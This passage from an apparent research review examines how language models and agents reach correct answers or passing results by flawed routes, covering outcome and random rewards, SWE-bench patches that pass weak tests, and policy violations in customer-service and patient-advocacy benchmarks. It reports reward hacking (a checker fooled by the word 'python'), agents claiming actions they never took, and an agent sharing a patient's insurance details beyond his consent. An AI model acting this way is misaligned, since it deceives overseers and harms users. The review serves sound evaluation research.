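A sound chain earns a reward of a on average, so its average advantage is (a − μ)/σ. For an unsound chain it is (b − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives

sound chains: (1 − p)(a − b)/σ

unsound chains: −p(a − b)/σ

If a is greater than b, the first is positive and the second negative, so training shifts probability from unsound chains to sound ones.

Suppose 30% of the chains are sound, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. The average reward is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, and σ is about 0.49. A group of 100 responses would look like this:

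| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sound chains | 27, each with +1.20 | 3, each with −0.83 | +1.00 |
| 70 unsound chains | 14, each with +1.20 | 56, each with −0.83 | −0.43 |

The 14 lucky responses make up 34% of the rewarded ones, and each gets as much credit as a sound solution. Unsound chains receive less reward on average than sound ones only because the other 56 unsound chains fail. If a and b stayed the same, the spurious share would fall to 13% with 60% of chains sound, and to about 2% with 90% sound.

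### When a shortcut works better than a derivation

The theorem averages over all unsound chains, which can hide a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. Suppose 15 of the 70 unsound chains use a shortcut that works 80% of the time, giving 12 right answers, and the other 55 are blunders that give 2 right answers in total. Then b is still 0.2, but the shortcut's average advantage is (0.80 − 0.41)/0.49, or about +0.8. Training therefore strengthens the shortcut along with the sound chains.

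As the blunders disappear, the average reward rises above 0.8 and the shortcut's advantage turns negative, but by then sound chains have only a small lead. If the remaining responses were split evenly between the two routes, the average advantage would be +0.14 for sound chains and −0.14 for the shortcut.

Wen and colleagues define a correct chain as logically accurate and complete, so a, the probability that such a chain gives the correct answer, should be close to 1. But a model can only attempt such a chain, and on a hard problem it may often fail. Suppose 30% of responses attempt a derivation and reach the correct answer 40% of the time, while the rest guess a formula and are correct 70% of the time. The average advantage is then −0.43 for attempting the derivation and +0.18 for guessing. Training would teach the model to guess, and about 80% of the rewarded answers would already be guesses.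 Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) trained Mathstral-7B, a small mathematics model, with outcome rewards while placing another model's draft solution in each prompt. When the draft was a correct solution to the same problem, the model learned to copy it. Its accuracy without drafts on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, was 54.2% before training, peaked at 57.2%, and then fell to about 36%. Ordinary outcome training without drafts raised accuracy from the same starting point to 70.8%.

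In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. They point out that if the goal is valid reasoning, a reward for a lucky answer is a false positive. The false-positive rate is then b and the false-negative rate is 1 − a. They measure the strength of the learning signal as one minus the sum of the two rates, which here equals a − b, the same gap as in the theorem.

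One study's main conclusion is that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. In one experiment, a checker accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy on simple arithmetic ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a reliable checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. In another study, models had to find a logical rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule was supposed to predict. One model listed the labels instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

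### Counting only answers with correct reasoning

Wen and colleagues also tested whether outcome training improves reasoning in practice. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with outcome rewards. On pass@K (the pass@N metric described earlier), Qwen2.5-32B catches up with the trained version as K grows and sometimes overtakes it. Other researchers had concluded from such results that outcome training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach.

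Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's successes after repeated attempts were lucky. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both the right answer and correct reasoning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the trained model kept a clear lead under this measure at every K up to 1,024. The lead was less apparent on MATH-500, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, a set with many physics problems.

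Deng found a small piece of supporting evidence. Four AIME 2024 problems seemed solvable by the untrained Mathstral model but not by one of the trained versions. None of the untrained model's correct answers to these problems came with a valid solution.

CoT-Pass@K depends heavily on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. At large K, a few wrongly accepted solutions can greatly affect the score. If a model reaches the right answer by luck 50 times and the judge independently passes 5% of such solutions, there is a 92% chance that the problem counts as soundly solved. This error would tend to help the untrained model, which has more lucky answers, so it probably doesn't explain the trained model's lead. A judge that wrongly rejects terse or untidy reasoning could explain some of that lead. Wen and colleagues had the judge check each chain several times, reported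 results under lenient, majority and strict rules, and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

For their most direct evidence on the spurious share, they repeated the training themselves and tracked the fraction of correct answers with correct reasoning. That fraction rose from the first steps onward, so by this judge's verdicts the spurious share fell. But accuracy improved faster. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, though a substantial part of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

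The number of lucky answers can grow even while their share of correct answers falls. For instance, if accuracy rose from 40% to 90% and the lucky share of correct answers fell from 50% to 30%, there would be 27 lucky answers per 100 questions instead of 20.

Models trained only on final answers can also give many correct answers with flawed reasoning. Using the strict grading described earlier, Guo and colleagues found flawed reasoning in about half the correct answers from two such models.

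### Reasoning that the answer doesn't need

Yu and colleagues found less encouraging changes during training. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR), which measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, fell on 19 of their 40 kinds of puzzle. The sufficiency score, which tests whether another model can get the same answer from the reasoning without seeing the question, fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Across all 40, accuracy gains correlated only weakly with changes in CIR (rank correlation 0.17, which could be chance) but more strongly with changes in sufficiency (0.57).

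These results are consistent with the theorem. If a model works out the answer internally before it writes, sound and unsound chains will be right equally often. Then a equals b, both average advantages are zero, and outcome rewards don't push the model toward writing good steps. In one type of puzzle that required a series of operations on a grid of numbers, the model's accuracy could improve while its text shrank to a vague plan.

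Yu and colleagues tested this explanation by training the model to answer without written reasoning. On puzzles where both scores ended below 0.15, the version that wrote out its reasoning was 5 points less accurate on average, while on the others it was 18 points more accurate. So the written reasoning did little to help the model answer the first group correctly.

Written reasoning could still have helped on some of those puzzles. The researchers took eight kinds of puzzle with scores near zero and, before outcome training, trained the model on worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini with the final answers removed. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% with outcome training alone, but reached roughly 50–63% when the model first trained on 64 or more worked examples. CIR ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05.

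This is likely because outcome rewards can strengthen only what a model already writes occasionally. If one response in a thousand uses a good method, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 will contain one. Adding a direct reward for CIR or sufficiency also improved both scores without lowering accuracy, but it didn't reliably help on puzzles the model could almost never solve.

### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked at what lucky solutions contain after outcome training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems, and four annotators examined flawed solutions that had reached the right answer. They sorted the flaws into six kinds:

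| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the right value after confused work that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
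| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the size of x | 15 |

Some kinds of flaw are more likely than others to cause errors on another question. Dividing by x without checking that it is nonzero is usually harmless, but cancelling digits almost always fails. Because the total counts every flaw, it would overstate the number of spurious routes.

One solution contains three of the six kinds of fault. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation for every positive integer n. The model tries two simple pairs, finds that neither works, and then proposes f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without explanation. It checks this pair only for n = 1 and declares it the only solution, making an algebra mistake on the way. Trying simple functions is a normal way to start such a problem, so the more serious fault is the missing proof.

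To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without written reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. They think the model had often memorized the answer in earlier training and gave it when the derivation failed.

The probe is consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it. A model could include the right answer among 64 candidates without remembering it. On one problem the answer was 809, and the candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which might reflect estimation as much as memory. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the results. The model's candidates included the right answer for at least a third of the problems on every benchmark, whereas 64 different blind guesses would include the right AIME answer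 only 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memory is only a correlation. Changing the numbers in the problems would be a better test.

They also tested stronger models on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only through flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The questions were selected because their answers are easier to reach than to justify, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions. The samples are also small, and the 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from about 5% to 31%.

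### Rewarding the solution against a rubric

Mang and colleagues then replaced the outcome reward with a rubric reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a list of criteria for each training problem, such as checking the conditions for a step or proving that no other solution exists. They trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against those criteria and used its scores as the reward.

The main result is that replacing outcome rewards with rubric rewards raised verified success within 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from 8 of the 30 problems to about 19. A problem counts as a verified success if at least one attempt has the right answer and passes a check of its reasoning. In the solutions examined, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model wrote longer solutions with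 more places to make mistakes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the rubrics and checked the final solutions, so the rubric-trained model may partly have learned to satisfy Gemini as a judge. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found good agreement, with no sign of bias towards the rubric-trained model. However, they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from using rubrics and how much from Gemini's ability as a teacher.

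Of the solutions that the rubric scorer gave a 0, 98.2% were flawed, but so were 17.6% of those it gave a 10. A model trained on these scores can therefore still earn full marks for some flawed reasoning.

### Random rewards that raise scores

Accuracy sometimes improves even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, with several kinds of reward.

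| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from training with correct ones. With Llama and OLMo models, however, random rewards usually improved accuracy only slightly or reduced it.

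Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math already had a good method that it didn't always use. In 65% of its solutions, it wrote Python code and then predicted the output, although it couldn't run the code. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, 95.6% of its solutions contained code. Without that training, making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points.

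This method seems at least partly sound. The model stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in the questions, though it stopped writing code when they rewrote the problem with a different story.

Recall may explain another part. *Reasoning or Memorization? (2025)* argues that Qwen2.5-Math had seen the test questions before. Gupta and Joshi report that, in that study, the model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and that only correct rewards gave stable gains on questions it hadn't seen. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

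Some of the gain may also be an artefact of a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the model's official chat format sharply reduced its accuracy before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the related criticism that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

### Why randomness has any effect

Rewards assigned by coin toss give right and wrong responses the same average advantage of zero, so the rewards themselves don't favour right answers. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement in accuracy to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can raise a word's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1, but a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to write. In their experiments, random rewards reliably improved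 accuracy only when clipping was on.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got a conflicting result with the same model and similar settings. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of the words, and they calculate that it contributed at least 17 times less than the rest of the training signal. Shao and colleagues report that results vary widely between runs without clipping, so some of the disagreement may come from chance differences between a small number of runs.

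Chen and colleagues also saw gains in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. They propose that strong models benefit more because they write fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. They measure the damage as the credit that right answers lose compared with correct rewards. If n of G responses are right, the expected damage is

n(G − n)/G

For 16 responses, this loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But under correct rewards, the right answers' total credit before scaling is also n(G − n)/G. Random rewards therefore remove all of that credit on average, and a strong model loses less only because it had less to gain. The formula may help explain why strong models train more steadily, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

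In the most recent explanation, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) say that the result depends on a model's "reachability", or how far further training can take it from its current state. They trained two versions of an OLMo model, one from slightly later in its original training, on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the later version generated the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The test used newly generated arithmetic problems, so remembered test answers can't account for the gains.

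The instructions in the prompt also affected accuracy. In a separate test on a third, still later version, the researchers replaced each question with random text but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

However, the 68.5% figure is from the best of 32 runs. Choosing the best run requires knowing which answers are right, so the selection reintroduces information that the random rewards left out. In the experiment with identical responses, the best run reached 80%, but the average gain in its group of 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Reachability also does more to describe which models improve than to explain how they improve. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause still unsettled.

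### Where the findings disagree

Most of the results about reasoning are compatible because the studies make different comparisons or measure different things. Wen and colleagues find that outcome training produces better reasoning than no such training, while Mang and colleagues find that it produces worse reasoning than rubric rewards. The 2022 results also suggest that feedback on steps works better than feedback on answers alone. Yu and colleagues measure whether the reasoning text affects the answer, which can change without any change in the share of correct answers that come from spurious routes.

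The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell during outcome training in the run by Wen and colleagues. It stayed about the same, at 11.4% and 12.1%, when Uesato and colleagues added outcome rewards to a model trained on human solutions. These results may really conflict, but the second model may have had less room to improve, and its raters' ranges are wide enough to hide a moderate change in either direction.

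A large rise in accuracy after outcome training doesn't show that the rewards taught the model to reason. In the random-reward experiments on MATH-500, only about 8 of the 29 points gained depended on rewarding the right answers. Shao and colleagues warn in a 2026 revision that such gains need not reflect real improvements in capability. The lead that Wen and colleagues found on AIME 2025 is less open to this objection, since the questions were new and the measure required correct reasoning.

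The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. A more informative experiment would train models from several families with correct and random rewards. People would then grade the reasoning behind the models' correct answers from before and after this training, using questions written after the models' original data cutoff.

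## Code that passes its tests and agents that succeed by accident

Most of the evidence so far concerns questions with one short answer, which a program can compare with the correct one. A bug can be fixed in more than one way, so people judge a fix by running tests. An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions such as editing files or sending messages, and people judge it by the state in which it leaves a system. A model can pass either kind of check without solving the task.

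### What a passing test means

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from public software projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request and the code as it stood at the time. It writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests from the project, including ones the developers added with their own fix.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Django, a web framework, must pass a database password to another program as text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. The tests use only passwords that are already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, though they would fail if the password were a number. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes another Django task, in which a patch corrected the visible output but left out a change needed where the software later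 processes web addresses, a step that no test covered.

A program is itself a method, because it produces an output for every input. A patch that handles only text passwords is therefore a fragile route. Adding tests, a form of counterfactual perturbation, can expose it.

### Audits of passing patches

For *SWE-Bench+* (2024), three researchers read 251 passing patches by an agent based on GPT-4 and compared them with the developers' patches. They judged 32 incorrect and 37 incomplete, a combined 27.5% of the patches they read.

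*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) covers 877 passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks. The benchmark runs only some of each project's tests. According to a review by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, running all of them exposed 68 of the patches (7.8%) as wrong. The study's researchers also searched for inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix behaved differently, and found them for 260 patches, 215 of which had passed the full set of tests.

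A patch that differs from the developers' fix may still be correct. The issue may not specify how to handle an unusual input, and the developers' fix may handle it in a way nobody intended. The researchers inspected 77 differing patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. If those 77 were typical of the 215, between 15% and 31% of all the passing patches would be wrong, depending on how many of the undecided ones are wrong. Wrong patches that neither method detected would raise these figures.

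Yu, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 write tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests missed. The model then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and more tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. An earlier method, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same patches (1.0%), so the share of wrong patches that an audit finds depends heavily on its tests.

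The 2,184 rejections come from 251 tasks, nearly nine per task, because different systems often make the same mistake. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than 11,041. Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. The new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult successor, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

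### Tests that reject good patches

Added tests are imperfect too, and some reject patches that work. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to details of the developers' fix. They revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Ignoring the new tests for all 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. Yu, Cao and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks affected, not the share of valid patches rejected.

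Two of the researchers read 100 rejected patches and assigned an error to each, most often faulty logic (47) or an incomplete fix (35). This suggests that most rejections were justified, although the readers knew that every patch had failed.

The original tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write such tests to validate one change, not to define what any solution must do. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that an automated check flagged 27.4% of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks as broken, and human annotators flagged 34.1%. In a separate revision of 102 Pro tasks, 75 needed changes because their tests enforced details the task never specified, such as exact strings or orderings.

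Such tests lower scores, but they also make some of the remaining passes suspicious. A model that produces an exact error message that the issue doesn't mention may have inferred it from the surrounding code, which is a sound route. It may also have guessed the message or remembered the original fix.

### What maintainers would accept

The evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, and these four did not know who had written each patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests.

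This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they approved only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. Without the adjustment, the acceptance rate for AI patches that passed the tests would be between a third and a half. The adjustment is uncertain because, with so few human-written patches, the 95% interval for their approval rate runs from about 54% to 80%.

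The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not solve the issue, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. Only the first two concern wrong behaviour, since a badly written patch that works is still a sound solution. METR shows the breakdown only in a graph, where many rejections are for quality alone, especially for GPT-5. The "roughly half" figure therefore measures how much work the patches still needed, not how many were wrong. The agents also had no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest one used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the leading models.

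*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) assesses the quality of the work that led to the patch. It scored 1,136 passing runs by eight models, partly by comparing each run's sequence of actions with those of other passing runs on the same task. It classified 122 of them (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes". The rate ranges from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

"Lucky" is too strong a word for many of these runs. In 42 of them, the agent kept trying until an attempt worked, which is unsystematic but can still produce a good patch. Sahoo and colleagues describe another 15 as unusual but valid approaches. The 41 partial fixes that passed because of gaps in the tests are the closest to spurious successes, and they make up 3.6% of all passing runs.

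### The right final state by the wrong procedure

In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and the benchmark mainly checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) also checked how the agent got there. They counted a success as corrupt if the agent broke a policy, misstated a policy or a fact, claimed to have done something it hadn't, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered.

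| Model | Shop: all successes | Shop: without violations | Airline: all successes | Airline: without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

On airline tasks, the corrupt share of successes ranged from about 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3. GPT-5 was also the judge. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the judge raised few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

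How strictly violations are counted matters here as much as it did for written solutions. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one violation in 48 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 perfect-scoring runs (83%) on a successor to τ-bench. But 62% of the violations across all of that model's runs consisted of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, a formal breach that need not affect the result.

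*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses a program instead of a model judge to check each action when the agent takes it. Its 47 simulations were built from real cases in which an advocate helped a patient get care, for instance by arranging a prescription and an order for a walker. Fourteen models tried each case three times. They reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a rule on the way in 254 of those 921 (28%). This share rose from 11% on light cases to 45% on hard ones. It was 36% for Claude Opus 5, which completed the most cases, and 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

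In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed the agent to contact his primary care office. The agent then booked an appointment at a different clinic, gave that clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and cited his consent, which did not cover it. Such shortcuts rarely saved effort. Vasudevan and colleagues compared runs by the same model on the same case and found that the run that broke a rule took six more steps on average.

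An agent can break a rule without succeeding by luck. The agent in the scooter case acted improperly, but its booking didn't depend on chance. Of the 254 runs, 164 lacked a necessary permission, 88 included a prohibited action and 126 included an action or message without confirmed evidence; some runs fall into more than one group. Those 126 runs, 14% of the successful ones, come closest to a spurious route because the agent relied on something it hadn't established.

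τ-bench also produced a few plainly accidental successes. The simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried the action out, and the run still passed.

### One prompt, two hidden worlds

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) identifies lucky answers without anyone judging a procedure or a written argument. Bronder gives the model a small table of five candidates, with one relevant entry missing, and asks whether exactly one candidate qualifies. Bronder tells the model that missing means unknown, forbids assumptions and allows one query, which would reveal the entry.

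In a simplified version, Ana meets every condition, and Ben meets every condition except one whose value is missing. Two hidden worlds fit this table:

| Ben's missing value | Correct answer | A model that answers "Ana" without checking is |
|---|---|---|
| No | Ana | Right by luck |
| Yes | Not established | Wrong |

The model receives the same text in both worlds, so its reasoning cannot depend on Ben's missing value. If it answers "Ana" without checking, whether it is right depends only on that value.

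A program detects unsupported answers by trying every permitted value of the missing table entry. If the correct answer changes with that value, a definite answer given without the entry is unsupported. The program uses only the visible table and the model's final answer, so a persuasive explanation can't affect the result. The check also doesn't require the entry's true value.

Bronder gave Qwen3-32B, an open model, 64 cases of this kind. The model looked up the missing entry in 41 and answered "not established" in 2. In the other 21 it named a candidate without support, and was right by accident in 11 and wrong in 10. It got 54 of the 64 cases right, but only 43 with adequate grounds. The spurious share of correct answers was 11/54, or 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 33%.

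The share also depends on how often the hidden world favours the guess. Let u be the fraction of cases with an unsupported answer and q the probability that such an answer is right. If all the other answers are correct,

spurious share = uq / [1 − u(1 − q)]

With u = 21/64 and q = 0.5, this gives 20%. If the guess were right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise from about 84% to 97%, and the spurious share would rise to 31%. The model would look more reliable even though it checked no more often. At 90%, though, a guess is somewhat justified as a *probable* answer, and the fault is in presenting it as established.

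Bronder then supplied the missing entry whenever the program detected an unsupported answer. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 that had been right by luck, which now had support. A rule that responded only to errors would have missed those 11, and it would have needed the hidden answers to identify the errors.

A later experiment tested whether the evidence itself made the difference or whether a second chance was enough. Qwen gave 33 unsupported answers in 512 responses. Bronder restarted each of the 33 from the same point with three replies that differed by one character:

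| Reply to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| The missing value undermines the answer | Withdrew 33 of 33 answers |
| The missing value supports the answer | Kept 33 of 33 answers |
| No information | Withdrew 0 of 33 answers |

The 20% share should not be taken as typical, even for this model. In three later experiments, Qwen gave unsupported answers in only about 5–6% of responses, and a version of Gemma 4 gave none in 512. In the largest experiment, most of the prompts that led Qwen to give an unsupported answer did so with only one of two random seeds. The tables were also artificial, and an agent in ordinary use would rarely have the missing entry pointed out to it.

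### Which tasks allow this design

The design needs a fact that investigators can withhold from the model. At least two possible values of that fact must fit everything the model has seen, and each value must lead to a different correct answer. The model must also be able to look the fact up or say that it doesn't know.

Many agent tasks could meet these conditions. An agent ordering a device for a patient could first ask the insurer whether the patient's plan covers it. In a coding task, the issue might not say how a function should treat an empty list, while another document in the project does. Investigators could prepare two versions of that document that specify different behavior, each with matching tests. An agent that passed one version's tests without opening the document would have been lucky.

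The design doesn't work for ordinary mathematics problems. The wording of the question about 23 apples determines the answer, so the same text can't have a different answer in a second world. The design also can't identify when a model has remembered the answer to a fixed question. Estimates for the contest problems discussed earlier still have to come from graders, altered questions or interventions.

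### Lessons from chance outcomes

Some agents write themselves lessons after each task and read them before the next. If an agent judges its decisions only by their results, as an outcome reward does in training, a lesson could lead it to repeat a decision that only worked by luck. Nakayashiki (2026) tested this in *Lessons from Luck* with 11 models and 256 invented tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices.

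Each task offered two tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run that used either tool and assigned it a success or a failure. The model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

After a chance failure of the better tool, models that read a lesson drawn from it chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. One more failure should hardly affect the choice, since it lowers the success rate of a tool with 270 successes in 300 runs from 90% to 89.7%. With the lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28%, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched.

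Not all of these switches were clear mistakes. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log described failures as independent one-off events, and about 18 points in the other half, where a recent failure might have signalled a continuing fault.

When Nakayashiki told the models writing the lessons to judge a decision by what the agent had known beforehand, the rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. A single instruction for both successes and failures, which also let the model say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither instruction made a clear difference for Mistral Large 4.

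Lucky successes, which add to the spurious share, had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. However, they could see from the log that it was the worse tool. The experiment did not test agents without such a record, which would have less reason to doubt a lesson drawn from a lucky success.

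## What the spurious share implies when conditions change

A spurious route can keep producing correct answers as long as the questions stay the same. Once they change, the loss of accuracy depends on the spurious share and on how often sound and spurious routes still produce correct answers.

Let A be a model's accuracy on the original test and t its spurious share. Then A(1 − t) of all its answers are correct and sound, and At are correct but spurious. Suppose every question now changes in some way. Let r be the fraction of the sound correct answers that stay correct, and q the same fraction for the spurious ones. The accuracy carried over is

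A[(1 − t)r + tq]

### How the better model can fall behind

Take two models and a change that leaves 95% of sound answers correct but only 25% of spurious ones (both rates are invented):

| | Accuracy before | Spurious share | Sound answers that survive | Spurious answers that survive | Accuracy carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 20% | 68.4% | 4.5% | 72.9% |
| Model 2 | 85% | 5% | 76.7% | 1.1% | 77.8% |

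Model 1 starts 5 points ahead and ends almost 5 points behind. With r still at 95%, the order reverses whenever q is below about 60%.

The same could happen to real models. In the study of solution hacks by Ren and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate than Kimi-K3, but graders flagged 21.0% of its correct answers and only 11.0% of Kimi-K3's. At the survival rates above, GPT-5.5 would keep 38.6% and Kimi-K3 40.9%. This assumes the flagged shares are right, which is doubtful given the graders' error rates.

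The formula leaves out wrong answers that become right. If a fraction w of them do, accuracy under the new conditions is (1 − A)w higher than the formula gives. If w is 20%, the difference is 2 points for Model 1 and 3 points for Model 2.

We also need q to predict the carried-over accuracy from the spurious share. If q equals r, that accuracy is Ar, whatever the spurious share. A spurious route can even hold up better than a sound one. If new horse pictures are blurry but still have the copyright tag, a classifier that relies on the tag will lose fewer correct answers than one that looks for a horse.

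### X-ray classifiers at new hospitals

The best-known case of a low q comes from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way, using COVID-positive images from scientific papers and websites and negative images from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease.

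The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain. One cue they used was the marker that labels the left or right side of the body, because its style differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a COVID-negative and a COVID-positive X-ray raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold for the negative image and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

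Other shortcuts still worked on the Spanish data. The networks relied on patient positioning, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, so either could serve as a shortcut there too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, and that a good result at a second hospital doesn't prove that a classifier uses those signs.

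Accuracy can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts. *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (2020) reports that CoroNet, a published classifier with 93.5% accuracy on its own data, missed most of the laboratory-confirmed cases in a dataset from Emory. Some infected patients have normal-looking X-rays, so even a reader using sound reasoning would miss some of these cases. DeGrave and colleagues tested this explanation on their own networks by counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop in performance remained.

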